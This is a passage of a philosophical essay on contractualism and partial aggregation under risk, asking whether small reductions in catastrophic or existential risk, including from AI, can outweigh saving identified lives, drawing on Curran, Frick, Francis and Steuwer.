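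For step 3, the essay uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million and the largest human-made risk other than AI at one in 30. The essay assumes that an effort to reduce either risk would lower it by about one part in 10,000. Each person's risk would then fall by one in ten billion for asteroids and by one in 300,000 for the human-made threat.

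These results depend on reading one part in 10,000 as a proportion of the risk. The essay also calls it a basis point, which normally means a hundredth of a percentage point of probability. A cut of that size would reduce everyone's risk by 30 times as much as the essay's larger figure and a million times as much as its smaller one. The essay concedes that a sufficiently high risk from AI would reverse its conclusion, and that each potential recipient of a bednet may also get only a fairly small reduction in risk.

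### People who may never exist

Most people who would gain from humanity's survival are not yet alive. Fischer and his co-author treat possible people as if they already had prospects that a donor could improve, so as to give them as much weight as possible. Many contractualists would deny that possible people have any claims.

Even so, the claims are minute. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs. Even if we knew who a future child's parents would be, their sperm and eggs could combine in about 7 × 10¹⁷ ways, each producing a different person. Any particular possible person is therefore almost certain never to exist. The donor's small effect on the risk of extinction shrinks the claim further.

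One could reply that a donor should be able to justify the choice to future people, whoever they turn out to be, rather than to each possible person separately. There will very likely be some future people, so the odds against any particular one existing would no longer matter. Fischer and his co-author reject this because contractualism is supposed to explain why people care about morality, and they think most people do not care about justifying themselves to those who may live in the far future. This is not a strong reason, because many people care just as little about justifying themselves to poor strangers abroad, and Fischer and his co-author do not think that weakens the strangers' claims.

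### Fates worse than death

The comparisons so far have been between risks of death. Fischer and his co-author admit that the result could change if some people faced something much worse. Suppose you can cut one person's risk of 50 years of torture followed by death from 0.0002 to 0.0001, or cut another person's risk of dying now from 0.2 to 0.1. The second cut is 1,000 times as large, but if the torture is more than 1,000 times as bad as dying now, the person at risk of torture still has the stronger claim. Fischer and his co-author find that plausible.

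Work on suffering risks (s-risks), which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, might therefore do better than other work on the future. Some s-risks involve extreme suffering for individuals, for instance suffering inflicted by a hostile AI. Fischer and his co-author doubt that this happens often enough to matter in practice, because AI would have to go wrong in a very specific way, gain considerable power and be able to cause suffering many times worse than death.

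They add that contractualists may have reason to ignore extremely small probabilities. They imagine a donor telling a child who got no protection from malaria that it was more important to reduce, very slightly, an already minute chance that some future people will suffer intensely. That would be hard to say to the child. But if a claim can be the stronger one in expectation and still not count, then its strength no longer depends only on how much someone's prospects improve. The essay would need another rule for when a probability is too small, and it does not supply one.

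### Two conflicts with longtermism

Longtermism also faces objections that don't depend on small probabilities. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, separates two kinds of conflict, and the first involves no uncertainty about who needs help now or whether the future benefits will arrive. For example, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Longtermists add up the benefits and favour the foundation, while anti-aggregative views favour saving the life.

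Sarah's choice involves risk. She can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers to very poor families, and improve the lives of about 1,000 households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI, for a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen accepts Frick's case for the ex ante view and concludes that anti-aggregative views favour GiveDirectly.

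Heikkinen argues that preventing extinction involves both conflicts, because the chance of success is tiny and coming into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. But the second point applies only to future people. People already alive would die in a catastrophe, which is as serious a loss as dying of malaria, so only the small probability weakens their claims.

Heikkinen also explains why the stakes-sensitivity argument seemed plausible. People readily agree that one may lie to save ten lives, but in that case each of the ten has a stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. The principle loses this plausibility in cases like Transmitter Room, where no single viewer's claim is nearly as strong as Jones's.

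Longtermists could compromise by restricting their view to future benefits that are large and probable enough to compete with present claims. Heikkinen thinks few real projects would qualify and advises longtermists to argue for full aggregation instead. Curran recognises that if anti-aggregative views forbid work on catastrophic risk, and perhaps on natural disasters too, some will take this as a reason to give up those views. Curran finds both sides' intuitions attractive and suggests that no moral theory may be able to satisfy them all.

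### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the ex ante view holds in cases like Miners, where improving one person's prospects worsens another's. The second is that tiny risks of death are irrelevant when compared with near-certain death, because otherwise a partial aggregationist could add up the 100 million claims and fund the research. The third is that, in practice, the charity that helps people now gives someone a much larger reduction in risk than work on existential risk does. The argument does not depend on rejecting all aggregation, or on the low probability that any particular future person will exist.

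The argument also assumes that the strongest individual claim settles what to do, which Frick does not fully accept. Suppose 1,000 other people will work in Jones's mine, and making it safer would save 20 lives in expectation. The ex ante view still implies that we should rescue Jones instead, and Rüger reports Frick's admission that the view "goes too far" here. Frick therefore lets other moral reasons, such as the total loss of life, sometimes override individual claims. This is why Heikkinen has to stipulate that Sarah's gift to AI research would do more good in expectation than one to GiveDirectly, but not overwhelmingly more. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. Someone who shares Frick's mixed view could tell Arthur to treat the ten patients, where the difference is only 50 lives against ten, and still put existential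 risk first if the real gap is anywhere near 4,000 to one.

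## Whether judging by outcomes reverses the verdict

On the ex ante view, Arthur's 100 million people have weak claims because only their prospects count. A defender of AI research can reply that Arthur should consider what would actually happen to people. If some of the 100 million will die without the research, each of those people, whoever they turn out to be, loses as much as any of the ten patients, so on the ex post view their claims against death are just as strong. Scanlon held a version of this view in 1998, and Reibetanz and Otsuka have defended other versions.

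### When each person runs a separate risk

Curran accepts that this reply works if the risks are independent. In this version of Catastrophic Risk, each of the 100 million runs a separate risk, so about 100 of them will die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur can be practically certain of saving dozens of people. He can tell the ten patients that treating them would have left about 50 others to die. All of these people have claims against death, so a partial aggregationist may add the claims up, and the 50 outweigh the ten.

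Since nobody knows how many people will die, the ex post view needs a way of counting claims. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) suggests ranking everyone in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and giving a claim to each position in the ranking. Suppose forty million Californians each run an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. There is a 63% chance that at least one will die, a 26% chance that at least two will and an 8% chance that at least three will. The worst-off Californian, whoever that is, therefore has 63% of a full claim against death, the second worst-off has 26%, and so on. Across all forty million positions, these fractions add up to one full claim, which matches the expected number of deaths.

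### When everyone dies or nobody does

The Californians come from a series of cases that Steuwer mostly takes from Otsuka. A comet is carrying a deadly pathogen towards the United States, and every way of stopping it has a side effect. One option will cost a man in Florida, Bob Johnson, his leg. Each of the others puts every Californian at a one-in-forty-million risk of death:

| Case | Side effect in California | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if anyone dies |
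|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A random wheel drops a ball on exactly one person | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each person and may fire | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| Gas | A harmless gas may turn toxic | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |

The average number of deaths is one in every row. In Wheel, Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg because somebody will certainly die otherwise. Steuwer added Gas to show a case where this reasoning fails. In Gas, the worst-off Californian's claim against death is discounted to one forty-millionth of its full strength, and so is everyone else's. The ex ante view gives each of them that same claim, so judging by outcomes makes no difference.

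Curran argues that catastrophes are like Gas:

1. An AI catastrophe, an asteroid strike or a supervolcano either happens and kills everyone exposed to it, or does not happen and kills nobody. The risk is correlated.
2. In the original Catastrophic Risk, then, no possible outcome contains 50 deaths, or 100. Either nobody dies or 100 million people do.
3. Each of the 100 million might die, so each has a possible claim against death, which Arthur must discount according to how much the research changes its probability.
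4. The research lowers that probability by only one in two million, so Arthur must discount each claim by 99.99995%.
5. Each of the ten patients has an almost undiscounted claim against death.
6. If Arthur compares claims one against one, the patients win easily.

The 50 lives are an average over possible outcomes, and nobody should expect 50 people to be saved. Curran's chapter on contractualism has a more extreme example, in which the same money could either give 100 million people a pill that saves 5,000 lives in expectation or save one patient. The ex post view can favour the pill if people's risks are independent, but it favours the patient if the risks are perfectly correlated.

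In the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Curran's working paper, Chappell questions why a view that judges by outcomes should discount claims by their probability. Either 100 million people die or none do, so why should a harm that never happens give anyone an ex post claim? Curran answers that a donor has to choose before knowing which will happen. For an ex post view to guide that choice, it has to cover how the donor could justify it in each outcome that might occur. Discounting claims by their probability keeps remote possibilities from deciding the choice. If curing someone's terrible migraine carried a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander, the bystander's undiscounted claim against death would forbid the cure.

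### Why the small claims still do not add up

A partial aggregationist could accept all six steps and still add up the 100 million discounted claims, which would come to 50 deaths. Curran gives three reasons not to add them up. First, Arthur cannot tell the patients that saving them would have led to 50 other deaths, because he is almost certain that it would have led to none. Second, he does not expect any real person to suffer the total harm that the sum represents. Third, the claims still fail the sacrifice test, as they did on the ex ante view.

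The first reason is the most distinctive, but it is weaker than it looks. Arthur can truthfully tell the patients that his choice created a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people. The dispute is about whether that chance is a good enough justification, and the fact that he does not expect to succeed does not settle it. The third reason is stronger, but it does not depend on judging by outcomes.

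Steuwer also discusses Victor Tadros's argument that correlation should matter this much. Suppose one option will certainly kill exactly one person. The other has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Both kill one person on average, but Tadros prefers the second because he thinks there is special reason to avoid certain harm. Steuwer objects that this gives the second victim's death less weight than the first's, even though dying is no less bad for someone when another person dies too.

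That objection also applies to Curran's treatment of catastrophes. If every death counts equally, a small chance of 100 million deaths should count as much as a set of independent risks with the same expected number of deaths. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists must choose between discounting claims by their improbability and treating equal expected losses of life equally. Gas shows that they cannot do both without letting trivial claims add up in cases like Transmitter Room.

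The philosophers whose view the reply relies on would not all make the same choice. Reibetanz departs from the ex ante view only when somebody is certain to be harmed, a condition that would exclude catastrophes. Strictly, it would exclude Guns too, though Steuwer finds it implausible that a tiny chance of nobody being hurt should matter so much. Otsuka says that the expected number of people who would suffer the harm is what matters in his cases. As Francis points out, this might lead Otsuka to favour preventing a correlated risk, although none of his own cases involves only a small chance that anyone will be harmed. So Curran's argument defeats one well-defined ex post view, but someone who counts expected deaths directly can reject step 3.

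### Discounting before or after the relevance test

Curran discounts the claims first and then asks whether what remains is relevant. An objection that Curran credits to Kowalczyk reverses the order. If the catastrophe happened, each of the 100 million would lose as much as a patient would, so their claims are relevant. On this view, Arthur should discount the claims only when he adds them up. They then come to the equivalent of 50 deaths against ten, so he should fund the research.

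Curran replies with the example of an airline that could save a great many passengers time by flying over a remote island, exposing its one inhabitant to a minute risk of being killed by a falling plane. Surely the airline may do so. But if we judge which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability, the islander has a full claim against death, which makes the passengers' convenience irrelevant. The airline could then never use the route, however small the risk, and an ex post view that worked this way would forbid almost everything.

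This is a good objection to the simplest form of Kowalczyk's proposal, but at least two other forms allow the flight path.

The first applies the test of relevance separately to each possible outcome. In the outcome where the plane falls, the islander's claim makes the passengers' claims irrelevant. In the far more likely outcome where it does not fall, nobody has a competing claim, so the passengers' claims count. After discounting for probability, the passengers' total is much greater than the islander's claim, so the airline may fly. Under the same rule, Arthur should fund the research.

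Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, shows the problem with this rule through the case of Anne, who is trapped in a mine where rescuers heard signs of life a few seconds ago. The money for her rescue could instead cure a very large number of sore throats. There is a tiny chance that Anne will be dead when the rescuers arrive, and in that outcome no other claim competes with the sore throats, so the rule counts them as relevant. If there are enough of them, they outweigh Anne's claim even after being discounted for how unlikely that outcome is. Since every real rescue might fail, the rule would give up the main thing partial aggregation was meant to protect.

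The second form, which Francis proposes, discounts a claim when asking whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant, but not when asking whether it remains relevant against a stronger one. The flight path shows only that a tiny risk of death should not make the passengers' convenience irrelevant. That doesn't make such a risk irrelevant when the competing claim is against certain death, and Arthur's case depends on whether it is.

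The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Catastrophic Risk | Flight path | Anne or the sore throats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount first, then test relevance | Treat the patients | Allowed | Rescue Anne |
| Test relevance across all outcomes, then discount | Fund the research | Forbidden | Rescue Anne |
| Test relevance within each outcome, then discount | Fund the research | Allowed | Cure the sore throats |
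| Discount only when asking whether a claim excludes others | Fund the research | Allowed | Rescue Anne |

Curran's rule and the last one both give the right verdict on the flight path and Anne but different verdicts on Arthur, so the flight path is no reason to prefer either rule. Curran needs the sacrifice test to exclude the last rule, so the argument again depends on whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to a near-certain one.

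Steuwer's article on contractualism makes two objections to the rule that a tiny risk of death is always relevant. In one, you can save only one of two people, and one of them needs an ambulance, which would put a bystander at a tiny risk of death on the way. The rule implies that you must save the other person. Steuwer thinks you need not, just as you need not choose whom to save by whether you could also cure somebody's sore throat. This implication is awkward for the rule, but hardly as bad as leaving Anne to die.

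The other objection is that once tiny risks of death are allowed to add up, an ex ante theorist can add them up too, so there is much less reason to switch to judging by outcomes. This seems right, and it means that the best way to save the ex post reply makes the ex post view largely unnecessary.

Discounting first also has a problem, which Steuwer illustrates with a sinking ship. Of the 10,000 people aboard, at most one is still alive. There is about a 50% chance that anyone is, and nobody knows who. If rescuers discount each person's claim separately, each is worth one 20,000th of a full claim, and a small benefit to enough other people could take priority over the rescue. If the ship had carried only one known person, with the same 50% chance of being alive, the rescue would have come first. Ranking people by how badly off they are avoids this result, because the worst-off person then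 has half a full claim. But Steuwer finds it troubling that this method gives a correlated risk so little weight, however many people it might kill. Steuwer concludes that nobody has yet worked out a plausible ex post version of partial aggregation, and takes this as support for the ex ante view.

### If claims never add up

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, asks what follows from refusing to add up claims at all. On Moreno's version of this view, which draws on Taurek and the philosopher Weyma Lübbe, the lifeguard should toss a coin to decide whether to save the five swimmers or the one.

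The size of the future can still matter on such a view. Someone who will not add up claims should look for the individual with the strongest claim. Most people who will ever live are probably still to come, so the person who could gain the most from help, or who will have the worst life, is very likely among them. This seems to favour focusing on the far future if one ignores the chance of success.

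Moreno compares two ways of lowering the risk of death for each of 1,000 people by one in a thousand. In the first, they are all on a ship, and you make it slightly less likely to sink. In the second, they all have a dangerous disease, and you give each of them a medicine that works independently of the others. Both save one life on average, but the chance that you save anyone is 0.1% with the ship and about 63% with the disease.

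This difference matters even to someone who never adds up claims, because a large group with independent risks is likely to contain at least one person whose strong claim you satisfy. In another of Moreno's cases, you can either relieve one person's medium pain for certain or give each of 100,000 people a 1% chance of relief from intense pain. The one person probably comes first on the ex ante view, but the 100,000 come first if we judge by outcomes, because some of them will almost certainly escape a worse pain.

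Moreno thinks work on extinction and AI alignment is like steadying the ship, because either would affect all future people together. In that case, the ex post and ex ante views agree, and both favour the near to medium term. There may be a "sweet spot" in the next few centuries, when many more people will have lived than are alive today and present actions may still affect them fairly predictably.

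The conclusion is tentative and does not rule out all work on extinction risks. Moreno allows that people who reject all aggregation can support such work if it has a high enough chance of success. A catastrophe that could happen within the next few decades is also a near-term problem. Moreno's argument against trying to prevent it rests on the small chance that a given effort will make the difference, not on how far in the future the beneficiaries live. Curran likewise allows that a whole programme of disaster protection may be likely enough to save lives even when no single project is.

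### The price of judging by outcomes

Curran thinks longtermists should be reluctant to rely on an ex post view even where it helps them. One problem is that, as in Frick's vaccine case, it can violate the ex ante Pareto principle, on which an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

Steuwer illustrates the conflict with two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind without treatment. One treatment gives both of them impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with 0.65. If each boy has an even chance of full sight, the second treatment has an expected value of 0.825 for each, so both should want it. But on an ex post view that gives priority to whoever ends up worse off, the first treatment is better, because the second is certain to leave one boy with only 0.65.

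Another problem with ex post verdicts is that a set of actions can be justified even though no single action in it is. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both views unsatisfactory and proposes a combination that compares both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

Contractualists should worry most about the objection that the ex post view may fail to respect the separateness of persons. Francis imagines a lottery with 100 million tickets. Bill holds one and will die if it comes up. You can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. Bill's risk is so small that you may surely prevent the broken fingers instead.

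Now suppose that 99 million people each hold a ticket. There is a 99% chance that one of them will die, so on the ex post view you should cancel the lottery. Yet Bill's risk is the same as when he was alone in it, and everyone else's risk is the same as his. If none of them would have a strong claim when alone in the lottery, it is hard to see who has one when they all take part. Otsuka answers that the victim will be a real person, even though nobody can yet say who. Francis replies that Bill might hold the losing ticket in both lotteries, and then the strength of his claim would depend on how many other people were at risk.

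## Whether small risks of death to many can outweigh certain death for a few

Francis's lottery is half of a longer argument, and the other half attacks the ex ante view. Together they lead to a position that keeps partial aggregation but still lets catastrophe prevention take priority. Francis introduces it with a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. There is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million people in New York will die, and otherwise none of them will. 100 Texans face certain death. You know all of these people by name. You can rescue the Texans or remove the risk to New York, but not both.

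Removing the risk would save 800 lives in expectation, so full aggregation favours New York by eight to one. The standard ex ante view favours the Texans, since each New Yorker's claim is a ten-thousandth as strong as a Texan's. Many ex post views also favour the Texans, because they discount the New Yorkers' claims for the high chance that nothing will happen. Arthur's choice between ten patients and AI research has the same structure, although each New Yorker has 200 times as much to gain as each person the research would protect.

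### Ted and the 800 random victims

Suppose instead that a lottery will pick exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and those 800 will die unless you step in. If you do, you cannot save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker still has a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, so the ex ante view implies that you should save Ted, even though this time 800 people will certainly die as a result.

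Philosophers call this the statistical lives problem. Unlike identified lives such as Ted's, statistical lives are those that will be saved or lost in a group when nobody knows in advance whose they will be. Francis allows that the certainty of Ted's death may count for something, but not enough to justify saving one person instead of 800.

In a second version, more lives are at stake and Ted stands to lose less. A lottery will select a trillion out of a quintillion Andromedans, who have the same moral status as humans, to die. You can save either the trillion or Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million, which is presumably irrelevant next to the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante view implies that you should save the hand. Francis considers this a reductio of the view.

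Steuwer defends the ex ante verdict, using a version of the roulette wheel case in which the wheel will kill ten of the forty million Californians unless Bob Johnson loses his leg. Many people would sacrifice the leg. Steuwer argues that this judgement fits badly with two others:

1. The government may vaccinate all Californians against a disease that would make them limp for two months, even though the vaccine has a one-in-four-million chance of killing each of them and will kill about ten.
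2. Saving Bob's leg matters more than sparing any number of people a two-month limp.

If ten random deaths also matter more than Bob's leg, the three preferences form a cycle. Steuwer would break the cycle by saving the leg rather than preventing the ten deaths, because none of the forty million people at risk has a claim as strong as Bob's. Each of them would have to call an ambulance for Bob even if doing so carried a one-in-four-million risk of being run over. Steuwer adds that describing the choice as ten deaths against one leg already assumes the ex post view. It could equally be described as one leg against a tiny risk for each of many people.

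Francis answers both points. First, partial aggregation leads to cycles even when nothing is uncertain, as in Kowalczyk's example of arms, fingers and lives, so one more cycle is no special reason to save Ted. Second, it is true both that eight million New Yorkers run a small risk and that 800 of them will die, so pointing out the deaths does not beg the question. The second answer seems right. The first works only against people who already accept cycles, and anyone who does not may prefer to give up partial aggregation altogether.

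Two features also make Steuwer's position less extreme. First, Steuwer gives a full claim to a victim whose fate is already settled, even if nobody knows who it is, such as the one Californian with a gene that makes a certain dust lethal. That person counts as doomed. The victims of a random wheel count only as luckless, because each had an excellent chance of surviving. Francis makes the New York lottery truly random so that its victims are luckless in this sense. Second, Steuwer accepts that enough luckless victims can override an individual's claim, just as most people who believe in rights think that one may violate a right to avert a disaster. A trillion deaths would presumably be enough, but Steuwer does not say whether 800 would be.

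### Frick's two kinds of reason

Frick deals with the problem similarly, by letting a second kind of moral reason override individual claims, as in the case of the 1,000 miners. Individuals' claims give rise to reasons of equity, which usually favour Ted. The second kind, reasons of wellbeing, comes from how much good an action does, and saving 800 lives does much more good than saving one.

Reasons of wellbeing seem to add up without limit. Lazar, following Horton, points out that enough prevented headaches would then outweigh a life, which is what opponents of full aggregation set out to deny. Frick recognises that reasons of wellbeing must be restricted to avoid this. But Francis says that if these restricted reasons allow 800 random deaths to outweigh Ted's but never allow headaches to outweigh it, they already amount to a theory of partial aggregation under risk, and reasons of equity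 are unnecessary.

Rüger adds that ex post contractualists could make the same argument. Their view forbids Vaccine 2, which would fail to save about 1,000 of the million children but would spare the rest a paralysed leg. They could say that forgoing so much wellbeing is too great a loss to ignore. Rüger suspects that a theory is not worth much on its own if its defenders can appeal to other considerations whenever it gives the wrong answer.

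Francis's charge that equity becomes redundant is too strong, however, because equity might still matter when the numbers are close. Someone could reasonably save Ted over two random New Yorkers but save the 800 over Ted. This position still gives up the claim that Ted's life comes first no matter how many statistical lives are at stake, and the contractualist case for putting identified people ahead of existential risk is much weaker without that claim.

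### What Bill's ticket rules out

The natural alternative is to judge by outcomes, which gives the 800 victims full claims whoever they turn out to be. Francis intended the lottery to show that this fails to respect the separateness of persons. The argument's first principle is that only individuals, not groups, have claims. The second, the individualist restriction on claims, is that the strength and relevance of a person's claim do not depend on how many other people have equally strong claims, or on whether you could satisfy those claims together.

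When Bill alone is in the lottery, his claim is too weak to make the 99 million broken fingers irrelevant. Under the restriction, his claim gets no stronger when 99 million people hold tickets, and nobody else's is stronger than his. The claims against broken fingers should therefore stay relevant, however many claims like Bill's they compete with. An ex post view implies that they are irrelevant, so it must either break the restriction or give a strong claim to something that is not an individual. Francis compares the lottery with 99 million ticket holders to one in which Ted holds 99 million tickets himself. Ted faces a 99% chance of death, and his claim makes the broken fingers irrelevant. An ex post view treats the two lotteries alike, even though nobody in the first faces a risk close to Ted's.

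A defender could reply that somebody in the first lottery has a strong claim, but that it is indeterminate who, because the draw is random. Francis answers by considering the ticket holders one at a time. Bill definitely had no strong claim when he was alone in the lottery, so by the restriction he definitely has none now. The same is true of Joanna, Elizabeth and the rest of the 99 million, so nobody is left who could have the strong claim.

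In a more down-to-earth example from Steuwer, a pollutant in the groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death for each person. If the state government decides for everybody, there is a 63% chance that someone will die, and an ex post view may forbid the chemical. If each county decides for itself, the chance of a death in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, is only about 1%, so the same view may allow the chemical there and in every other small county. The verdict can therefore change with who decides, even though each person's risk stays the same.

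### From random deaths to a shared risk

Francis then combines the two objections:

1. You should save the 800 random New Yorkers rather than Ted, because the New Yorkers' claims are relevant even though he faces certain death.
2. By the individualist restriction, each New Yorker would have an equally relevant claim if nobody else were in the lottery.
3. By the same restriction, a New Yorker's claim stays the same if the risks become linked, so that all eight million die or none do.
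4. So in Deaths vs Risks of Death the New Yorkers' claims are relevant, and together they outweigh the Texans' claims.

Francis concludes that even a small risk of some harm is always relevant when compared with the certainty of the same harm. He also argues that a claim is irrelevant only if raising it against the stronger claim would be disrespectful. It would be disrespectful, for example, to tell someone who is about to die that other people have sore throats. But Francis doesn't think saving New York would show disrespect to the Texans, even if it were wrong.

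Step 3 matters most for catastrophes, because Curran can accept that random victims outweigh Ted if their deaths are practically certain, but deny that a shared and very unlikely disaster would do so. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a contractualist reason for this distinction. Contractualism requires people to justify themselves to actual individuals, so Zameska gives standpoints that we know belong to somebody priority over standpoints that may belong to nobody. Two risks with the same expected number of deaths may therefore call for different treatment. The standpoint of the lottery's first victim certainly belongs to somebody, but the New York disaster will probably have no victims.

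This view, though, is hard to reconcile with the idea of looking at the situation from each person's point of view. To know how strong her claim is, a New Yorker must first find out how her risk is connected to her neighbours' risks, even though that connection makes no difference to her own chance of survival.

Curran's sacrifice test is a more direct challenge to the conclusion, since people must often run small risks to save someone from near-certain death. But each New Yorker's risk of one in ten thousand is not all that small. By the cycling figure used earlier, it equals the risk of riding 3,500 miles, and it is not obvious that a stranger could demand that much. And if Francis's first step is right, the test can hardly be right for smaller risks either. With a bigger population and the same 800 deaths, each person's risk could be as small as one likes. The test would then discard all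 their claims, and Ted would be saved while 800 other people died.

### Three kinds of strength

Small risks of death now seem to be both strong and weak. They count against certain death, but Bill's tiny risk cannot make a broken finger irrelevant. Francis explains this by separating three roles that strength plays in Voorhoeve's procedure for partial aggregation:

- *Relevance-retaining strength* is a claim's ability to stay relevant when it competes with a stronger one.
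- *Irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to make weaker claims irrelevant.
- *Aggregative strength* is how much it adds to the total once it counts as relevant.

Voorhoeve's procedure uses the same number for all three. Francis's "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance" view uses the expected loss for the second and third, but sets the first by the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely. This view underlies Francis's rule on discounting, which allowed the flight path and supported rescuing Anne.

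On the made-up scale used earlier, a death is worth 100 and a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. The New York case then looks like this:

| | One New Yorker | One Texan |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance-retaining strength | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevance-making strength | 0.01 | 100 |
| Aggregative strength | 0.01 | 100 |
| Number of people | 8,000,000 | 100 |
| Total if relevant | 80,000 | 10,000 |

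The Texans' claims exclude any claim with a relevance-retaining strength below 10. Each New Yorker's claim has a relevance-retaining strength of 100, so it counts, and together the New Yorkers' claims outweigh the Texans' by 80,000 to 10,000. The standard ex ante view would use 0.01, each New Yorker's value in that sum, as the relevance-retaining strength too, and would therefore discard all eight million claims before adding anything up.

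However, setting relevance by the worst possible harm can let minor harms outweigh a death. Suppose that 200,000 people have headaches worth 0.001 each, and that each headache has a one-in-a-billion chance of being an undetected fatal haemorrhage that treatment would prevent. Because each person might die, each claim has a relevance-retaining strength of 100. The headaches then add up to 200 and outweigh a certain death, which is worth 100. The obvious fix is to test the two parts of each claim separately and count only the risk of death, which comes to 0.02 for the whole group. This keeps the verdict on New York but makes the view more complicated than Francis's version.

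Lazar reaches a similar rule by a different argument. Lazar holds that a possible death is relevant when compared with another person's high risk of death, and that its improbability matters only when the claims are added up. In one of Lazar's examples, you can remove either one person's 50% risk of death or a one-in-a-million risk to each of ten million others. Lazar would help the ten million, because that saves ten lives in expectation instead of half a life.

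But Lazar rejects a strict one-against-one test of claims. How much risk a person must bear to save others can depend on how many would be saved, and Lazar thinks the strength of claims should follow the same pattern. Francis admits the individualist restriction is the crux of the argument and challenges anyone who rejects it to find another reason for opposing full aggregation. Lazar's account of duties of rescue is a candidate, since nobody has a duty to die to spare other people headaches, however many there are. So even if the restriction fails, there may be a good case for saving New York.

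### Migraines and a random death

Francis considers two objections. In the first, one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless you help, and everyone in Texas will have a migraine unless you help them instead. Each Californian faces only a minute risk, so nobody's claim is strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant. If there are enough Texans, the view implies that you should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die.

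Horton finds it bizarre to put an identified person's life, but not a statistical life, ahead of any number of trivial harms. He also thinks this distinction undermines the intuition behind partial aggregation, that deaths matter more than headaches. Francis replies that the cases differ because a particular person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint about being abandoned, which no Californian has.

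Francis uses in-flight entertainment systems to show that people see a difference between small risks of death to many and certain death for a few. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills about 100 to 330 people a year. Few people conclude that airlines must remove the screens. But the case for stopping production would seem much stronger if it leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year.

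The example is flawed because the pollution deaths are an estimate spread over the whole planet, while the allergy deaths have an obvious cause and remedy. Either difference could explain why people react more strongly to the allergy deaths. Norcross used a similar example to argue that people do not really believe that lives always come before trivial benefits. The standard ex ante view also lets the Californian die, so this objection gives no reason to prefer that view to Francis's version.

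The verdict on the Californian does bring back Steuwer's cycle. On Francis's view, saving Ted takes priority over curing any number of migraines, preventing 800 random deaths takes priority over saving Ted, and curing enough migraines takes priority over preventing the 800 deaths. If you have all three options, Ted's claim makes the migraines irrelevant, and you should save the 800. If somebody else rescues Ted first, you should cure the migraines and let the 800 die. Other versions of partial aggregation also let a third option change the ranking of the first two, but few examples are as uncomfortable as this one.

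### Who is Superman?

The second objection is that whom you should save can depend on how you describe the people at risk. In one example, a virus has infected everyone in a city. It will kill Superman and do everyone else a harm just too small to be relevant when compared with certain death. You can cure either Superman or everyone else. You know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and you think both equally likely. If you assign claims by legal name, two men each face a 50% risk of death. Their claims are not strong enough to exclude the others, so you should cure everyone else. If you assign a claim to "Superman", he faces certain death and you should cure him.

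This matters because Francis has just argued that nobody in the lottery has a strong claim, and an ex post theorist could bring one back by assigning it to "whoever loses most". For cases in which the person deciding and everyone affected have the same information, Francis proposes that each person gets exactly one claim, which must match their own view of the risk they face. Nobody in the lottery thinks they have a 99% chance of dying, so nobody gets a claim that strong. The rule does not cover Superman, who knows who he is, and Francis leaves such cases open.

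The problem largely disappears for catastrophes that kill everybody or nobody, because everyone faces the same risk. In New York, "whoever loses most" has a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, and so do Clark Kent and every other resident.

### What this means for spending on catastrophes

Francis mentions real choices that resemble the hypothetical one between New York and Texas. A government may have to choose between medical care and preparing for an unlikely pandemic, a philanthropist between relief after one disaster and preparation for the next, and voters between saving lives today and civil defence against nuclear war. If Francis is right, when both options would prevent deaths, the decision depends on which saves more lives in expectation, even if one of them lowers each person's risk only slightly. With eight billion people alive, cutting everyone's risk of death by one in 80 million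 would then be worth as much as saving 100 people from certain death.

Even someone who never adds up different people's claims might support a government policy of saving the greater expected number. Francis, crediting Otsuka, notes that the policy could be in everyone's interest before anybody knows whether they will be a New Yorker or a Texan. That argument is less useful to a donor making a single gift, because the people who need help now already know who they are.

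Francis's view sets no minimum probability, so it does not address the worry about tiny chances of saving enormous numbers of people. It also implies that enough trivial benefits could outweigh the whole catastrophe-prevention programme, because a person's claim to a one in 80 million cut in their risk of death is far too weak to make a headache irrelevant.

How much extra weight an identified life should get is another open question. Francis gives it none, mainly to keep the theory simple, but says a more complicated version could give it some. That choice could decide Arthur's case. If one identified life counted as much as six statistical ones, the ten patients would count as 60 lives, more than the 50 that the AI research would save. The 100 Texans would count as 600, still fewer than New York's 800.

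## Whether bednets are also small risk reductions spread over many people

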